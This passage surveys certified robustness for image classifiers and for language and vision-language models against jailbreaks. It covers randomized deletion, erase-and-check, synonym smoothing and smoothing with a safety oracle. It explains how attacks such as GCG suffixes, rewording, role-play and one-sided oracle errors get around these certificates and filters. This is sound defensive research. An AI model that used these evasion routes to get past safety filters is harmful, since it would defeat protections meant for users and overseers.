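People shape a learned perturbation set by choosing the pairs of images it is learned from. Someone decides that a foggy picture and a clear one should have the same label, and the generator extends that decision to pictures nobody has looked at.

### What people have judged

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS against human judgements of adversarial images. They used participants' answers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, to measure how noticeable seven types of adversarial change were at several strengths. LPIPS correlated well with the answers across all seven types. This supports using it to compare the strength of different attacks, since an ℓ∞ limit and a limit on recolouring otherwise have no common scale.

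A metric that follows human judgement well on average, as LPIPS does, is not enough for a certificate. The proof has to hold for every image in the set, and an attacker will look for images on which the metric and people disagree. Voráček and Hein's classifier shows that such images exist for a large share of CIFAR-10.

The NIGHTS results are also based on human choices, but people made those choices about unaltered pictures. The attack tests reuse them as the correct answers for the altered pictures, which assumes that people would make the same choices after the changes. That assumption is reasonable when the changes are barely visible.

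Whether a change alters the label is a separate question from how visible it is. People can easily see a heavy crop or a coloured filter and still name the object. Laidlaw and colleagues limited their set to changes that people cannot notice, so it leaves out many attacks that would work in practice. Tramèr and colleagues asked people to name altered MNIST digits, and a set based on labels would need similar experiments on photographs.

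A perceptual set that contained every invisible change would also contain small norm balls, because people often cannot see changes of a few grey levels. It would therefore be harder to certify against than the norm ball it replaces. If a change of two grey levels is invisible, Voráček and Hein's classifier can withstand all invisible changes on at most 23% of images, whatever its LPIPS certificates cover. If a change of eight levels is also invisible, no published classifier could certify much more than 42% of CIFAR-10 images against the full set, since that is about the best certified accuracy for the ℓ∞ ball alone.

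Brightness changes, contrast changes and shifts come closest to being both provable and acceptable to people, but they cover only a narrow range of attacks. No broader set has both a valid proof and good evidence that its boundary matches what people perceive. One option is to combine Voráček and Hein's prototypes with features from a Lipschitz network like LipSim's. A certificate of radius r in those features would cover every ℓ2 change up to r, as well as any larger pixel change that barely changes the features. Such a classifier would probably share the low accuracy of other Lipschitz networks. It would also depend on the features capturing everything that matters to people, and Tramèr and colleagues' proof implies that getting this exactly right is as hard as classifying images perfectly.

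## Can guarantees be given for language and vision-language models?

Changes to an image have a natural unit, the size of the change in pixel values, but changes to text do not. An attacker cannot change a word by 2%, and a defender cannot add Gaussian noise to it, so certificates for text usually limit how many words or tokens an attacker may insert, delete or substitute. These counts match meaning poorly, and nobody has found a norm that picks out the harmless rewordings. Deleting "not" takes one edit and reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase that preserves the meaning may share hardly any words with the original.

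Majority voting is also difficult when the output is free text. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 50,000⁵⁰ different 50-token answers, and two noisy copies of a prompt will rarely produce the same one. A vote therefore only makes sense after the answers have been sorted into a few classes. Each vote also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to generate a whole response token by token.

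Proofs computed from the network itself have not supplied the missing guarantees, because both bound propagation and Lipschitz bounds are difficult to apply to attention. Most work on language models therefore uses smoothing or a similar method, and treats the model as a black box.

### Deleting tokens at random

Randomised deletion adds noise to a text by deleting each token with probability ψ. The defender repeats the deletion many times, classifies what remains each time and takes a vote. The certificate covers every text within a given edit distance of the input, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another.

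Deletion can protect against substitutions because it sometimes removes all trace of them. Suppose an attacker substitutes r tokens. With probability ψ^r, the random deletions remove all r of them, and what remains is the same as if the defender had started from the original text. The attacker can influence only the other copies. If the leading class wins a share p of the vote on the original, it wins at least

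p − (1 − ψ^r)

on the altered text. With two classes, the prediction cannot change while this is above one half. At a fixed deletion rate, inserting or deleting r tokens does less damage than substituting them, so the same limit covers any mixture of r edits.

With a prompt of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and a deletion rate of 90%, the classifier sees about 20 tokens at a time. If it returns the right class on 99% of the copies, that class keeps at least 52% of the vote after six substitutions, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. After seven, the bound falls to 47%, and even a unanimous vote would raise it only to 48%. The certificate therefore covers six substitutions, or 3% of the prompt.

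The formula does not include prompt length, so the certificate for a 1,000-token text also covers six edits at this rate, although a classifier could probably work with far less than a tenth of the text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate with length. It deletes each token of an n-token text with probability 1 − k/n, which leaves about k tokens at any length, and sets a minimum rate for short texts. With k = 20, the rate for 1,000 tokens is 98%. If the vote share stays at 99%, the certificate covers 33 substitutions, again about 3% of the text.

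Noise that depends on the input can invalidate a smoothing proof, as it did for Gaussian noise. AdaptDel avoids this because its deletion rate depends only on the input's length, which an attacker with r edits can change by at most r. For every combination of up to r insertions, deletions and substitutions, the certification program computes the new length, the new deletion rate and the worst possible vote.

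Huang and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, on film and business reviews, spam and unreliable news. Compared with earlier methods, the mean certified radius rose by more than 50% on average, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2%. They also report that the median certified region contains up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts. That amounts to only four or five extra edits, because with 500 positions and 50,000 possible tokens, each additional substitution multiplies the number of texts by several million. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

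The arithmetic of hidden tokens also rules out the certificates that Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report for Llama-3-8B in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their method masks random tokens in copies of a prompt and takes a vote over the results. When they keep 70% of the tokens, their certificates cover 14.6 changed tokens on average, but no valid certificate at this rate can cover even one. If the model complied whenever it saw a particular trigger token, an attacker who put that token in the prompt would get it into 70% of the copies and win the vote. Their proof arrives at a condition that no vote could meet at this rate, but the printed theorem has a weaker one. With 30% of the tokens kept, a valid certificate could cover at most one change, and they report 22.5. In their tests against actual attacks, which do not depend on the theorem,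 the success rate of one standard attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

### Checking every shortened prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) automates jailbreaking by searching for a string of tokens, often gibberish, to append to the request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence called erase-and-check. A safety filter labels the whole prompt as harmful or safe, then does the same for every version with 1 to d tokens removed from the end. If the filter labels any of these harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

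The proof is short. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter flags that request, the system rejects the attack, whatever tokens were added.

Certified accuracy is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. On AdvBench, a standard collection of such prompts, this lower bound was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose. These figures hold for any d, but a larger d requires more computation, and the amount rises steeply if the attacker can put tokens elsewhere. For a prompt that arrives with 200 tokens, the filter has to make the following number of checks.

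| Tokens the attacker may add | Checks |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 3,811 |
| Up to 3, scattered anywhere | about 1.3 million |
| Up to 20, scattered anywhere | more than 10²⁷ |

Each additional check could also flag a safe prompt by mistake. When up to 20 tokens were erased from the end, the system still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. Safe prompts have no certificate, and Kumar and colleagues see little need for one, since few users would try to get their own harmless requests rejected.

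The guarantee holds only if the attacker starts with a request the filter recognises and leaves every word of it in place. If the attacker rewords the request, the proof does not establish that the filter will flag the new prompt. The Llama 2 filter missed 8% of AdvBench, and an attacker who finds one such wording needs no suffix.

Certificates for long suffixes also have the problem of excessive invariance that arose with images. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that 20 added tokens can make a harmful request harmless, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. Erase-and-check is then certain to give the wrong label. This mistake is tolerable in a safety filter, because it errs towards caution, but it would matter more in a classifier for which both kinds of error are serious.

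### Replacing words with synonyms

Some defenders care less about added gibberish than about small rewordings, such as "polite" in place of "thoughtful". Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, tried to certify GPT-3.5 against word substitutions. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model cuts the text down to its most informative words.
2. A program replaces the words at randomly chosen positions with synonyms, and does this 1,000 times.
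3. It groups the resulting sentences by meaning, using numerical representations from another network, and keeps only the largest group.
4. GPT-3.5 classifies the sentences in that group, and the majority wins.

Suppose the shortened text has n words, s of them stay in place, and the attacker changes d. Writing C(n, s) for the number of ways to choose s words out of n, the vote share of any class can then change by at most

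γ · (1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s)).

The fraction is the chance that the program replaces every word the attacker changed. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, is supposed to reflect how reliably the synonyms preserve the meaning. The answer is certified if the gap between the top two classes is more than twice this bound.

On average, the reported certificates cover 1.58 changed words for film-review sentiment, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for maths word problems. Plain masking with the same shortening step covered 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. Wang and colleagues also report a speed-up of about 6.8 times over a method that uses a language model to fill in the masked words.

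These radii look more like estimates than certificates. A classifier that changed its answer whenever it saw an altered word would lose the full amount in the bound, so setting γ below 1 assumes that GPT-3.5 does not behave this way. Even γ = 1 requires that the replacement not depend on the original word, but synonyms do depend on it, because a thesaurus offers different alternatives for "polite" and "thoughtful". Keeping only the largest group discards votes, which can invalidate the usual calculation, as Khilji and colleagues showed for images. The radius also applies to the shortened text, and changing one word in the original might lead the language model to keep different words, which could count as many changes.

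The formal perturbation set also allows any substitution, not only synonyms. In a one-line film review, swapping "brilliant" for "dull" reverses the correct answer, so a large certified radius would be a defect because the model would give both versions the same answer.

### Pictures shown to a vision-language model

A vision-language model receives a picture as numbers, so Gaussian noise works as it does for an image classifier. The remaining difficulties are the open-ended output and the computation required. To handle the open-ended output, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, add an oracle, a second model that sorts responses into harmful and harmless. The defender keeps the text prompt fixed, adds noise to the picture many times, generates a response each time and counts the oracle's labels. Together, the two models form a two-class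 base classifier, so the usual smoothing theorem gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of responses labelled harmless.

The idea also applies to a robot with a fixed list of commands, with each command treated as a class. For open questions, the oracle can judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and the vote is then between groups of equivalent answers.

Since each vote costs a full response, Seferis and colleagues worked out how the radius depends on the number of samples n:

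1. If the true vote share is p, the lower confidence bound is on average about p − z√(p(1 − p)/n). Here z depends on the permitted failure chance and is about 3.29 for a chance of 0.001.
2. The expected radius is roughly σΦ⁻¹ of that bound. To get a simple formula, they approximate Φ⁻¹(p) by 5.063·(p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135) and use the slope of this curve to estimate how much radius the sampling error costs.
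3. They then average over inputs, assuming that nearly all of them have a vote share above 0.7. The average radius, as a fraction of what unlimited sampling would give, comes to about 1 − 1.64·z/√n.

By this formula, 100 samples give 46% of the full radius, 1,000 give 83% and 10,000 give 95%. Experiments on the open model LLaVA 1.6, with Gemma 2 as the oracle, agreed well with this, as 100 samples gave about half the radius of 10,000. Certified accuracy fell by only about 15%. Seferis and colleagues conclude that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples suffice with minimal loss, which is fair for the accuracy but not for the radius. On four A100 graphics processors, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38, compared with about 1.6 for an ordinary response.

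The oracle will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it mislabels a share ε of responses in each direction. If the true harmless share is p, the observed share is q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, and therefore

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

If q is above one half and ε is below one half, then p is at least q. Seferis and colleagues infer that a defender can use q without knowing or correcting for the oracle's error rate.

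This works only if the oracle errs equally often in both directions. An oracle might recognise every harmless response but miss 40% of the harmful ones. If 60% of the responses are harmful, it would label 64% of all responses harmless: the 40% that are harmless and another 24% that are harmful. At σ = 0.5, the procedure would then certify the picture and prompt as safe up to a radius of about 0.18, although most of the responses are harmful. Such a one-sided error is plausible in practice, since there is reason to disguise a harmful response but not a harmless one.

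In that case, smoothing still proves that the oracle will label most responses harmless throughout the ball. Those labels may be wrong, and the oracle's error rate on ordinary responses may not carry over to responses that an attacker has influenced. A majority is also a low bar for safety, because almost half the responses could be harmful near the edge of the certified radius. A system that showed the user a single response would therefore not have the protection of the vote.

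The certified changes are small, too. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples, the largest possible radius is about 1.6, which is equivalent to changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour picture by roughly one grey level. A user trying to jailbreak a model can upload any picture and can also rewrite the text prompt, whereas the certificate applies only to a fixed prompt. The guarantee is better suited to a case such as a robot's camera feed, if an attacker can alter the feed only slightly.

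### The largest models with certificates

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it can in principle protect closed models. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general and a method that needs only this access. The largest model with a published certificate appears to be OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024). Chen and colleagues used it as a safety detector, which judges whether a prompt is harmful. Their certificate covers that judgement, not GPT-4o's replies. They mention that one could certify a model's replies with a judge, as Seferis and colleagues do, but expect useful radii to be hard to obtain.

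Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certified decisions about text and pictures together. They used LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language safety classifier, on memes whose caption and picture each look safe alone but are hateful in combination. They derived a single worst case for both kinds of noise because, with separate certificates for the caption and picture, an attacker could stay within both limits and still change the joint decision.

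Both groups smooth text by replacing random tokens with others from the vocabulary. The table gives the average number of token changes their certificates cover.

| Detector | Where the attacker may change tokens | Average certified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Anywhere in the prompt | 2.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | In a padded region at the end | 6.41 |
| LLaVA-Guard | In an added suffix | 3.07 |
| LLaVA-Guard | Anywhere in the prompt | 0.33 |

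The LLaVA-Guard averages leave out examples that neither the text certificate nor the joint one could cover, so they make the method look better than it is. With five or more suffix tokens, almost nothing remained certified. Certifying one example took about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics processor.

Even these small numbers depend on a very sensitive detector. Using a threshold from Chen and colleagues, Delattre and colleagues flag an input if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look harmful. In their tests, the noise replaces each suffix token with probability 25%, so it removes all of a five-token suffix in one copy out of 1,024. That is enough to flag the input, whereas a majority vote could not certify a single token under the same noise.

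The result is close to a randomised version of erase-and-check and has the same weakness with safe inputs. A safe input passes only if the detector misjudges fewer than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies. Delattre and colleagues report that smoothing lowers accuracy, mainly because of the noise in the text.

Real attacks go well beyond these sets. Kumar and colleagues cite results in which GCG suffixes of 20 tokens succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues built a stronger version of GCG and used it on three open models, where it reduced the robustness of nearly every non-random defence they tested to 0% or close to it. Defences that randomise the prompt still held for 62% to 88% of prompts, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the randomness only hampered the attack's search, since 20 tokens should be enough to change a detector's output. Nobody knows how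 robust these detectors are between the six or so tokens that Chen and colleagues can certify and the 20 at which they expect failure.

Many jailbreaks are not limited to a fixed number of token changes. Some wrap the request in a long role-play, and others rephrase it entirely. A certificate for two token substitutions, or even twenty, does not cover either kind of attack.
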